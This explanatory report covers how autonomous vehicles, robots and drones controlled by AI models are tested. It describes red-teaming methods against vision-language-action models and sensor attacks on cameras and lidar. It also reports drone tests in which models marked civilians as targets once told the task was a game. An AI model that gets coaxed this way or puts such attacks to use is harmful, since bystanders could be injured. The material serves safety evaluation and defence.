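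Kalra and Paddock's formulas still hold, but their imagined fleet of 100 cars is out of date. It was larger than any known fleet in 2016, whereas Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, now drives millions of miles a week. The 11 billion miles also reflect the small improvement they assumed, which takes far more driving to detect than a large one. A fleet that caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have an 87% chance of showing that it was safer after about 570 million miles.

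The required mileage also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for vehicle components. Using that level for a whole fleet would replace the 3 in the rule of three with 0.7 and cut the mileage by more than three-quarters, but a fleet just as dangerous as human drivers would then pass the test half the time.

### Importance sampling

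Simulated miles cost less than real ones, but with random sampling, testers need just as many to demonstrate the same failure rate. Katz and colleagues point out that estimating a near-collision probability of 10⁻⁹ would require billions of simulated encounters. Importance sampling reduces that number. Testers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then correct the estimate for the difference.

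In the earlier example, ten disturbances push a vehicle sideways, and the vehicle fails if their sum, S, reaches 10. This happens in about one run in 1,280. If the simulator raises the average of each disturbance from 0 to 1, S averages 10 and half the runs fail.

To correct for this, testers weight each failure by its true probability density divided by its density under the shifted distribution. For a single disturbance x, the ratio is e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x − 1)²/2), which simplifies to e^(½ − x). Multiplying the ratios for all ten disturbances gives

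weight = e^(5 − S)

A run that barely fails, with S = 10, counts as e⁻⁵, or 0.0067 of a failure. A run with S = 12 counts as 0.0009, because a sum that large is much rarer in reality. Safe runs count as zero. Testers add up these weights and divide by the total number of runs, including the safe ones. The result settles at about 0.00078, or one in 1,280, which matches the result from plain sampling.

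The shifted simulator needs far fewer runs, though. To measure the failure rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, it needs about 340 runs, whereas plain sampling needs about 123,000 because it has to produce 96 failures.

A badly chosen shift can be worse than none. Suppose an engineer gave the first disturbance an average of 10 and left the other nine alone. Half the runs would again fail, but nearly all those failures would involve one violent gust. Most real failures come from many small pushes, which this simulator would almost never produce. A thousand runs would therefore nearly always yield an estimate below one in a billion, at least 780,000 times too low. The number of failures would not reveal the error, although the engineer might notice from the weights that one or two runs accounted for almost the whole estimate.

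Katz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a suitable distribution can be hard. They describe the cross-entropy method, which improves the distribution over several rounds, typically by refitting it to the runs that came closest to failure. Adaptive stress testing can also help, because the most likely failure it finds is a natural place to centre the shifted distribution.

### Accelerated tests for driverless cars

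In traffic, the shifted distribution has to cover the manoeuvres of every nearby vehicle, and most moments of driving contain nothing dangerous for a learning algorithm to learn from. Feng, Liu and colleagues addressed this in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Nature, 2023) by training the surrounding vehicles to drive normally most of the time and make a hostile manoeuvre at selected moments. They removed the uneventful moments from training and joined the remaining ones together, so that the algorithm learned only from critical situations. They then weighted the test results to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic.

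They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If the same gain applied to road deaths, 2,700 to 272,000 miles of testing could replace the 272 million. They also tested a real automated vehicle on physical tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic.

Chen and colleagues did not use such weighting in their tests with red vehicles, so nobody can convert their 85% collision rate into a crash rate for normal traffic.

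The speed-up depends on how well the testers anticipate the car's weaknesses. If they train the hostile traffic against one driving program and then test another, many of the manoeuvres may target faults the second program doesn't have. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) proposes addressing the shortage of informative moments with risk fields, which give a learning program continuous guidance about danger.

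### What Waymo's record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with smaller totals in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

It counts all its own crashes, regardless of fault, using the reports that federal rules require it to file. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles driven by passenger vehicles on the same types of road, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary between neighbourhoods.

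| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference over 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 841 fewer (82%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 357 fewer (82%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 55 fewer (95%) |

The injury comparison includes one debatable adjustment. Waymo raises the human rate because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%, which is still large. Waymo does not make this adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

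The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The institute found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's result, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

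The second figure is less certain, because it is based on 64 crashes and on the researchers' judgement of which ones a reasonable person would have reported. Random variation in a count of 64 gives it a range of about 59% to 75%. The results also differed between cities, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless miles. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) also notes that companies' safety claims lack a common yardstick.

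Waymo's comparison also omits crashes that a driverless car might provoke between other vehicles. It counts a crash only if there was contact with the Waymo vehicle. This rule makes the comparison fair, because police data leave out human-driven vehicles that made no contact. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison would have excluded this crash even if the Waymo had been hit, because it happened on a freeway.

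The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the figures show that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than the current mix of drivers, but not how they compare with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo has made that comparison in other research but says it lacks the mileage data to express it as a crash rate. The results also don't carry over to every place. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, and Waymo notes that its current cities get no appreciable snow.

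There is much less evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would be expected to cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would have fallen just short of the 272 million miles that the rule of three requires. This comparison is rough because the national rate covers freeways, rural roads and motorcycles. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a significant result on deaths alone, so it groups them with serious injuries.

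The reduction in that combined category is convincing, although it is based on few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for the large random variation in a count of three, the reduction is between 85% and 99%.

A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans reached the opposite conclusion. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, the report found that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers, but a single incident made up a third of the evidence. Professional drivers are a reasonable standard for a taxi service. But if there were three incidents, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4 because of random variation alone. That range is too wide to show which is safer. Waymo's published driverless miles also all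 come from cities other than New York.

To learn about deaths sooner, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results make it plausible that the software would reduce deaths. But the sample includes only crashes that human drivers had, so it cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make, such as discarding a pedestrian's tracking history whenever it reclassifies her.

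The evidence is now strong enough to reject the scepticism in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, January 2026) about injuries on city streets like those Waymo already serves. That scepticism is still reasonable about deaths and about companies that don't publish their mileage.

Waymo's figures also combine every software version it has used, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. The rule of three, however, assumes the system doesn't change during the test. A new release starts with no miles of its own, and evidence from earlier versions applies to it only to the extent that the changes did not make the system less safe.

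### Errors that more simulation cannot remove

Importance sampling corrects only for the distortion that testers introduce deliberately. The "true" probability in each weight comes from a model of the world, so a mistake in that model carries through to the result. An engineer who overlooked the correlation between gusts in the ten-disturbance example would still get one in 1,280 instead of about one in 90, and running more simulations would only make that wrong answer more precise.

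For aircraft, the models used to develop ACAS X drew on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Katz and colleagues add that there may be too little data for new types of aircraft, so modellers have to rely on expert judgement.

Flight tests provide only a coarse check on the simulator. The developers of ACAS Xa, the version designed to replace TCAS, flew 279 scripted encounters, used the data to update their simulation tools, and found several performance problems. Even if all 279 encounters had matched the simulation, the true mismatch rate could still have been as high as 3/279, or about 1.1%, by the rule of three. That bound is optimistic because it treats scripted encounters as a random sample of real ones.

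A simulated failure rate of one in a billion therefore mostly describes the model, and is weak evidence that the real rate is that low. Comparing simulated rates can still show which of two designs is safer, provided the model's errors affect both in much the same way. Aviation authorities and researchers keep checking systems after approval. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X gives a pilot an instruction to avoid another aircraft, it also broadcasts a record of the instruction, and the authorities and researchers collect these records and study them for signs of a problem.

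### Why an attack success rate is not an accident rate

An attack success rate is the share of test runs in which the intended failure occurs, while an accident rate measures how often failures happen in ordinary use. Corso and colleagues define the probability of failure as an average over the disturbance model, so each condition counts in proportion to how often it arises. A red team instead averages over conditions it chose because they are dangerous.

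The ten-disturbance vehicle fails in 50% of runs under the shifted distribution and in 0.08% under the natural one. The vehicle is the same in both cases, so the roughly 640-fold difference comes entirely from the choice of conditions. Testers can convert one rate into the other here because they know both distributions, but a reader who sees only a published success rate can't make that conversion.

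Deliberate attacks have no natural rate for testing to estimate. The harm depends on how many people try an attack and how often they can repeat it, so an attack that works half the time does no damage if nobody uses it. Even a 1% success rate is a serious threat if the attacker can easily retry. By the rule of three, the chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts is then about 95%.

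Past data are also a poor guide to how often attacks will occur, because the probability of each attack depends partly on the defence. Gusts of wind don't change when engineers improve an aircraft, but attackers can study a new version of a system, share what they learn and switch to a different method.

Red teams can still produce a useful measurement by stating a threat model, trying to find the best attack within it, and reporting how often that attack worked and how much time, money and access it required. If 300 attempts all fail, the rule of three puts the success rate of attacks chosen in the same way below about 1% with 95% confidence, but an attacker who chooses attacks differently could succeed more often.

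## What has red teaming found in robots and drones controlled by general-purpose AI models?

The collision-avoidance and driving systems described so far each do one job. Developers also control robots and drones with general-purpose AI models, which learn from large collections of text, images and video and can attempt almost any task a person describes. Testers of these robots and drones have to consider the many ways a person might word a request and the many objects that might be nearby.

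### From an instruction to a movement

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe two ways general-purpose AI models control robots. A language-model planner chooses among skills the robot already has, such as grasping a cup, and other software carries out each skill. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction directly into the robot's movements. In both designs, each movement changes what the cameras see, which affects the next movement.

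A robot's safety depends on what happens to the people and objects around it, so testers can't judge it just by reading the model's output, as they can with many chatbot failures. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot may have recognised the cup and planned correctly but acted on an out-of-date estimate of the cup's position, in which case testers who checked only the plan would have missed the error.

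A filter that checks only the instruction can also miss hazards in the robot's surroundings. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, point out that a filter can reject a request to pour bleach onto an electronic device without anyone running the robot. "Close the laptop" would pass such a filter, but when they gave that instruction with a pair of scissors in the way, the robot closed the lid without moving the scissors, which could have broken the screen.

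Instructions may also have less influence on a robot's movements than users expect. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave one vision-language-action model a blank instruction, and it still completed 47% of its tasks, compared with 94% with the usual instructions. In many scenes, the images alone were apparently enough for the model to carry out the task.

### Ordinary instructions, reworded

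A 2024 demonstration showed that people could talk robots run by language models into harmful acts. Red teams have since also searched for failures that need no malicious request. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), who cite the demonstration in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, looked for ordinary instructions that a robot should be able to follow but doesn't.

In embodied red teaming, the language model GPT-4o receives a picture of the robot's surroundings and a short description of a task, such as opening a drawer. It writes five sets of instructions, and the program keeps the most varied set. A simulated robot then tries each instruction, and the ones it fails to carry out go back to GPT-4o as examples for the next round.

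In a simulator called CALVIN, a robot model named 3D-Diffuser succeeded 90% of the time with the standard instructions and 53% of the time with the red team's. In another simulator, RLBench, its success rate fell from 79% to 3%, probably because the model had learned from instructions that all followed fixed templates. OpenVLA, a much larger vision-language-action model, picked up a Coke can in 76% of attempts with the standard instruction and 31% with the red team's.

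Much of the drop came from rewording alone. When GPT-4o rephrased CALVIN's instructions without a picture or any information about the robot's failures, 3D-Diffuser's success rate fell to 67%. It never opened the drawer when told to "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself."

Some failures may be the red team's fault. One of the lowest-scoring instructions told the robot to open a drawer, but the task appears to have been to push something into it.

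Most of these failures left a job undone, which is rarely dangerous unless the job was to stop or move away. But Karnik and colleagues also found harmless instructions that led the robot to knock objects off the table. One instruction was to rotate a blue object by ten degrees and keep it in place. They give examples of this behaviour but don't report how often it happens.

### How RedVLA plants a hazard

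Zhang and colleagues kept the instructions the same and changed the scene. Their method, RedVLA, typically adds an object such as a knife or a wine bottle to a scene in which the robot normally works safely. It then searches for a position that leads the robot to do something unsafe. They state the general problem as follows:

maximise E[C(τ)] over s′ and l′, subject to E[R(τ)] ≥ δ

Here s′ is the altered starting scene, l′ is the instruction and τ is the run that follows. C is the total safety cost of the run, R is the total reward for doing the task, and δ is the lowest reward that counts as success. E is the average over repeated runs. The constraint excludes scenes that make the task impossible, such as one in which knives completely cover the cup the robot has to fetch.

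There are three kinds of safety cost:

- A state-level cost arises from a single moment, such as the gripper closing on a knife.
- A cumulative cost arises when a minor event happens too often, such as the robot knocking a bowl more than three times.
- A conditional cost arises when one event follows another, such as the robot turning on a stove and then putting a book on it.

An object placed at random often has no effect on the robot, so RedVLA starts with a recording of the robot doing the task safely. It marks where the gripper closes, where the arm travels more than 5 cm in a second, and where the arm repeatedly moves up and down. Human annotators put the object in one of these areas and adjust it until a trial model behaves unsafely. The annotators and a reviewer then check that the robot could still do the task without a collision.

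A refinement loop adapts the scene to the model under test:

1. The robot attempts the task while the program records the path of its gripper.
2. If the aim is a collision, the program finds the point where the gripper came closest to the object. If the aim is a dangerous grasp, it finds the nearest point at which the gripper closed.
3. The program moves the object one centimetre towards that point, or less if a full step would make the scene physically impossible.
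4. The robot tries again. The loop ends when the unsafe act occurs or after ten rounds.

The loop uses only the robot's movements, so testers can apply it to a model whose internal workings they cannot see.

### What happened to the six models

Zhang and colleagues built 135 hazardous scenes in LIBERO, a simulator of table-top and kitchen tasks, and tested six vision-language-action models.

| Model tested by Zhang and colleagues | Intended unsafe act occurred | Task completed | Both in the same run |
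|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.9% | 39.0% | 36.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.5% | 51.0% | 46.8% |
| VLA-Adapter | 89.9% | 53.2% | 49.9% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 91.6% | 50.2% | 48.1% |
| π0 | 93.2% | 60.7% | 57.6% |
| π0.5 | 95.5% | 67.0% | 63.6% |

For every model, more than 90% of the runs that completed the task also included the unsafe act. A benchmark that recorded only task completion would have counted all of those runs as successes.

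The rates in the first column show how often the search succeeded within ten rounds of refinement. When Zhang and colleagues replayed finished scenes once on the model they had refined them for, the unsafe act occurred less often, in 59.3% of runs for π0.5 and 45.9% for OpenVLA. Scenes refined for one model also worked fairly well on others, so a developer can reuse them as a starting point for testing a new model.

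Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable. The table seems to support this, but its averages give equal weight to ten groups of scenes that range in size from 3 to 35. Weighting every scene equally raises OpenVLA's rate to about 87% and π0.5's to about 96%, which shrinks the gap from 31 percentage points to about 10. Most of the original gap comes from just 14 scenes with conditional costs, where the robot has to complete several steps before anything dangerous can happen. OpenVLA completes only 53.7% of such long tasks even without a hazard, so its lower rate in these scenes may reflect an inability to complete the steps, such as turning on a stove with a book on it, rather than safer behavior.

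The experiments also applied the feasibility constraint more loosely than the formula does. The formula requires the tested robot to succeed often enough on average, while the annotators checked only that a careful robot could succeed. In one group of three scenes, none of the six models completed the task. In another scene, the robot had to set a moka pot on the stove, but the annotators had replaced the pot with a book. They judged the scene feasible because the robot could avoid the book or turn off the stove, but neither action would complete the task. Putting a book on a lit stove is still a failure, but it is weaker evidence that the robot chose a dangerous way of doing a job it could have done safely.

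Zhang and colleagues also tested π0 and π0.5 on real Franka robot arms, which had to put a cup, a carrot or a pear on a bowl. The arms succeeded more than 90% of the time in ordinary conditions. When there was a knife on top of the target object or cups along the arm's path, they grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials. These rates are imprecise because there were only ten trials per task, and nine successes out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The trials still show that the behaviour isn't limited to the simulator.

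### A monitor trained on the failures

Zhang and colleagues used their findings to train SimpleVLA-Guard, a runtime monitor for π0. At each step, it calculates a risk score from the signals inside π0 that precede a movement. If the score exceeds a limit based on safe runs, the monitor halts the robot.

The training data came from 400 safe and 400 unsafe runs, excluding runs from two tasks that the researchers held back for testing. Half the safe runs contained a hazardous object that the robot had avoided. Without those runs, the monitor could have learned to stop whenever it detected a knife.

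The monitor cut unsafe behaviour by up to 59.5 percentage points. In simulated red-team scenes, on tasks included in the monitor's training, the share of runs with the intended unsafe act fell from 90.9% to 31.4%, a relative reduction of about 65%. On the two tasks not included in its training, the share fell from 98.3% to 46.7%.

The monitor also stopped some harmless work. In ordinary scenes, π0's success rate fell by about 4 percentage points on familiar tasks and 10 on unfamiliar ones. Whether the monitor is worth using depends on how often hazards occur and how serious they are. Suppose a robot performs 1,000 familiar tasks and ten of them involve a hazard like those in the tests. At the measured rates, the monitor would prevent about six unsafe acts and cause about 40 more tasks to fail. Most people would accept that to prevent knife wounds but not to prevent toppled cups.

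### Forecasting failures without running the robot

Embodied red teaming and RedVLA both run the robot repeatedly, which is practical in simulation but slow and risky with real hardware. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast failures from pictures instead. They studied two control programs that had learned to grasp objects from more than 3,000 demonstrations. These programs were narrower than the models Zhang and colleagues tested but, like those models, turned camera images directly into movements.

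The method starts with photographs from the robot's cameras in normal conditions. An image-editing model changes one feature, such as the lighting or the colour of the table, and a second model discards poor edits. The control program then processes each edited picture, and the testers measure how far its internal representation of the picture is from its representations of familiar pictures. If the distance exceeds a threshold, they count the picture as abnormal.

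The researchers set the threshold using the robot's known success rate. Both programs succeeded about 65% of the time in normal conditions, so the threshold marks about 35% of the pictures from those conditions as abnormal. If 90% of the pictures from a new condition are marked abnormal, the forecast success rate is 10%.

Majumdar and colleagues compared their forecasts with more than 500 real trials under twelve altered conditions. The forecast success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one program and 19 for the other. Each real rate came from only about 20 trials, so chance could account for much of the difference. The method also ranked the conditions fairly well by difficulty. For example, it correctly predicted that changing the table's height would do much more harm than having a person stand nearby. The height change cut the success rate from about 65% to about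 10%, while the person made little difference.

The researchers used the forecasts to help decide what to teach the robot next, collecting about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where one program was forecast to do worst. After retraining, the program succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions. It also improved under other lighting and background colours that the new demonstrations didn't cover.

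Embodied red teaming depends on a language model to generate instructions that might fail, and predictive red teaming depends on people to list the conditions that might matter. Predictive red teaming's forecasts also miss anything that doesn't show up on camera, such as an object being heavier than it looks. Because Majumdar and colleagues used only pictures from the start of each task, their forecasts provide little information about hazards that depend on what the robot does next.

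Choromanski and colleagues addressed this last problem by simulating whole episodes. They adapted Google's video generator, Veo, to produce what the robot's four cameras would see as it moved. In a comparison with more than 1,600 real trials, the simulator ranked eight versions of a robot model accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved.

They then added hazards to the pictures and looked for instructions that were safe or unsafe depending on how the robot carried them out. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand on its way to the block. A real robot did the same when the researchers rebuilt the scene with props. But the simulated episodes last only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appear from nowhere while the gripper is touching something else, so testers need to confirm each finding before treating it as a fault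 in the robot.

### Questioning the robot's picture of the world

Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025), at NASA's Johnson Space Center and the University of Michigan, used red teaming at an earlier stage, while people and software were still deciding what a robot needed to know. In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, a simple chatbot questioned a team of ChatGPT and one of the researchers. The team had to improve a list of situations the robot might face and actions it could take.

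The questioning had three levels. The chatbot first went through possible combinations of situation, action and outcome, so the team could remove impossible ones and prepare for unlikely ones. It then challenged assumptions about what had to be true before an action and what would follow from it. Finally, it asked broader questions, such as whether independent records of failures existed for that kind of work.

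After five rounds in each of eight settings, standard planning software used the improved lists to plan around randomly chosen problems. It succeeded in 350 of 400 tasks, or 87.5%. The results ranged from 50 of 50 in home repair to 32 of 50 in a scenario about a nuclear attack.

These successes were only in planning. In physical trials, the robots responded safely to hazards in 10 of 12 cases, including all seven in a mock lunar habitat but only three of five in a mock household. Sheetz and colleagues traced both failures to hazard detection, which relied partly on colour and failed when the lighting changed. Whenever the robots detected a hazard, they responded correctly. More questioning about plans would not have fixed the fault, because the robot never detected the hazard.

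### Models directing drones

In November 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI tested whether general-purpose models would help run an autonomous weapon. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that the company tested 14 models from eight developers. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes three exercises, in which models marked targets in drone images, marked and ranked targets in satellite images, and took part in a long simulated drone survey.

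In the survey, a model reported whether people were visible below an observation drone. When it reported people, a strike followed, and the model then saw pictures of the aftermath. In one version, the model also chose where the drone would fly next. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations and saw an aftermath image after 20 of its reports. Most models continued after seeing casualties. In the drone images, models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets.

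*AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half the models identified targets as soon as Vals AI asked, and almost all did so once told it was for a game. No separate safety filter blocked any of the requests.

These results are strong evidence that refusals would not reliably prevent such models from being used in a weapon, but much weaker evidence about how the weapon would perform. Vals AI did not measure targeting accuracy or test a deployed system, and most of its drone scenes used generated images. It also did not ask the models to make the final decision to strike, which it says they typically refuse to do.

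A model might behave differently if it believed the people were real, but someone building a weapon could tell it the same story about a game. The models' answers also matter more than a chatbot's usually do, because other software could pass the marked targets directly to a drone.

### From a table top to a deployed machine

The table-top studies give good evidence that certain faults exist. Real robots grasped the knife, touched the hand and closed the laptop on the scissors, so these failures aren't caused by simulator errors. But attack success rates like RedVLA's don't measure how often a robot in a home or warehouse would hurt someone.

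The tasks are also easier than most real work in ways that affect safety. RedVLA's simulated arms were fixed in place, and each run lasted at most 26 seconds. Gao and colleagues note that people and objects keep moving while a robot computes its next action. RedVLA didn't test for this, since its knives and bottles were stationary. Halting is usually safe for an arm on a table, but a drone that cuts its motors in flight will fall, so the results for SimpleVLA-Guard may not apply to aircraft.

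Testers also cannot assume that RedVLA will work on every new machine. Zhang and colleagues chose tasks that current models already perform well, because the search redirects a robot's purposeful movements, and a robot that can barely do its job makes few of them. RedVLA also looks only for dangers on a list written in advance, so a low score would mean only that the robot had avoided those dangers.

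Most of these tests examined the model without the rest of the machine. A deployed arm may have force limits, a separate collision detector or an emergency stop, any of which could prevent an injury if the model makes a mistake. The Tempe crash shows why testers can't assume these safeguards will work. To find out whether a planted knife would lead to an injury, they would need to repeat the scene with a harmless replica of the knife on the complete machine, with its safeguards running.

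## What can a deliberate attacker do to an autonomous system?

In the robot tests with planted knives, testers could put the knives anywhere, but a real attacker has to reach the system through its surroundings, sensors, radio links, suppliers, updates or remote operators.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by the first point at which the attacker corrupts information the system relies on. A laser can cause a collision by putting false measurements into a robot's sensor. A printed note can also cause one if the robot obeys it. In that case the robot has read the note correctly but given it authority it shouldn't have, so a better camera would not help.

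Some of these attacks are already in use. Armed forces routinely jam and imitate satellite navigation signals, and intruders have hidden malicious code in software updates. The attacks on cameras, lidar and AI models described below are demonstrations by researchers.

### Altered road signs

In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. An image classifier, a program that labels pictures, identified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car. The classifier was a research program and did not control the car.

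In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried such attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. On the roof of a car park, they drove each car at 5 mph towards altered stop signs or 25 mph signs. They made the stickers using three published methods, including the 2018 one. Carmakers keep their software secret, so the researchers designed the stickers to fool publicly available programs and hoped they would also fool the cars.

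Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two hid the stop sign from the same car every time, and one of them used the 2018 method. The overall success rate was 6.7%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% against research programs that the stickers had not been designed to fool. But with only three runs per combination, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 63%.

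Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory explains many of the failures. Three of the four car models kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after it disappeared, until they passed its position. An attacker trying to hide a sign from such a car must succeed every time the car might recognise it. If an attack had a 90% chance of working at each of 20 independent detection attempts, it would hide the sign on only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of approaches. The same memory makes fake signs more effective, since one false detection is enough. A fake sign with a 10% chance of being detected at each attempt would register on 88% of approaches. Successive attempts are not independent, so the true difference would be smaller.

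Memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled did have it.

Later stages of the driving system can also stop an attack, but they do not always do so. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites tests in which attacks made one component miss objects more than 70% of the time without changing how the whole system drove. It also cites attacks in which patterns on the road surface made lane-centring systems leave their lane before a driver could react.

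A stored map is a useful defence against altered signs because a car with the locations of stop signs on its map doesn't depend on recognising each one. The map helps less with temporary signs.

Real attacks on driverless cars have been cruder. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Stopping was the cautious response, but it gave the protesters an easy way to block a street.

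### Why repeated stripes confuse a stereo camera

A stereo camera estimates distance from two pictures taken side by side. An object appears in a slightly different position in each, and this difference, the disparity, is larger for nearer objects. The distance is

Z = fB/d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the lenses and d is the disparity in pixels.

To measure the disparity, software has to find the same point in both pictures. It usually compares a small area of one picture with areas along the same line in the other and chooses the best match. On a striped surface, many areas look alike. *DepthVanish* (2025) points out that if the stripes repeat every s pixels, disparities of d, d + s and d − s all fit about equally well.

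Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the lenses are 12 cm apart. A striped object 10 metres away has a disparity of 12 pixels. If its stripes repeat every 4 pixels, disparities of 8 pixels (15 metres) and 16 pixels (7.5 metres) also fit. A mismatch of two stripes can make the object appear 30 metres away.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that an attacker can use simple repeating patterns to control this error closely. The team, from the University of Florida and two Japanese universities, traced the weakness to the way stereo cameras divide a scene into pixels and to the calibration that aligns the two views. They tested:

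- two widely used matching algorithms, BM and SGBM
- three deep-learning models, PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch
- SGM-DDC, a model that combines stereo pictures with lidar
- two commercial stereo cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435.

The algorithms, models and cameras all had the same basic weakness. With the ZED2, an attacker could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The formula helps explain why the error was larger when the obstacle appeared farther away. In the example above, a mismatch of one stripe either adds 5 metres or removes 2.5, depending on its direction.

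In the road test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of that vehicle appear closer than it was to the system driving the vehicle behind. Half a second of projection was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. The attack also worked at up to 40 km/h in CARLA, a driving simulator.

Needless braking mainly endangers traffic behind the car. Making an obstacle appear 20 metres farther away could be more dangerous because the car might brake too late. However, the road test demonstrated a false alarm, not a collision. In the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), project leader Sara Rampazzi warns that drones and robots could swerve or crash for the same reason. Her warning is a reasonable inference from the distance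 errors, but it is weaker evidence than the road test.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that existing defences did not work. Their own defence detects and suppresses false distances using similarity scores, which measure how well areas of the two pictures match. For the older algorithms, they changed the software to recognise a repeated pattern and avoid choosing the wrong match. For the deep-learning models, they changed how the models respond to such patterns. Rampazzi argues that this addresses the cause, whereas training on more patterned pictures would not.

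The repair would be useful even without attacks on stereo cameras. Rampazzi notes that striped fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error, and users of commercial depth cameras have reported that metal grilles looked close enough to stop a robot.

But repetition doesn't always work. *DepthVanish* tested a small patch with a plain repeated pattern, and the estimated distance was 7.1 metres instead of the true 7. The Florida team found that a small pattern could be enough if the attacker placed it well. So a tester who sees no effect from one striped poster can't conclude that the camera is safe.

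Attackers can also try to hide an object from the system. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a pattern that covers a whole vehicle and makes it blend into the background on a stereo camera system's distance map. A stereo system needs both views to measure distance, so the second camera can't serve as a backup. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), contaminating the cover of one camera corrupted the combined distance estimate even though the other camera had a clear view.

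### False signals to sensors

An attacker can aim a projector or laser directly at a sensor. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes shining two lights at a stereo camera so that two separate spots of glare register as one nearby obstacle.

Because lidar relies on reflected laser pulses, an attacker's laser can add false reflections or interfere with real ones. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built equipment that tracks a moving vehicle and aims at its lidar automatically. One of their attacks removes real objects from the lidar's view and can work even on recent lidars that give their pulses a recognisable pattern. They tested it at night on a private road, using a real vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, and limited the speed to 5 km/h to avoid damaging the site. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) demonstrated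 a similar attack on a moving robot that used lidar to work out its position.

Sound and electromagnetic waves can also distort a camera's images. *AD²* (2026) found in simulation that disturbing only some of the frames significantly worsened driving. Its detector gave promising results but was not tested against adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change their method to defeat it. The paper argues that adapting would be difficult because it would require very precise signals.

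Cleaning up the images afterwards also has limits. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, two image-enhancement methods left roughly 30–45% of the distance error uncorrected in daylight. One method used in these tests also removed real lights, including a vehicle's headlights.
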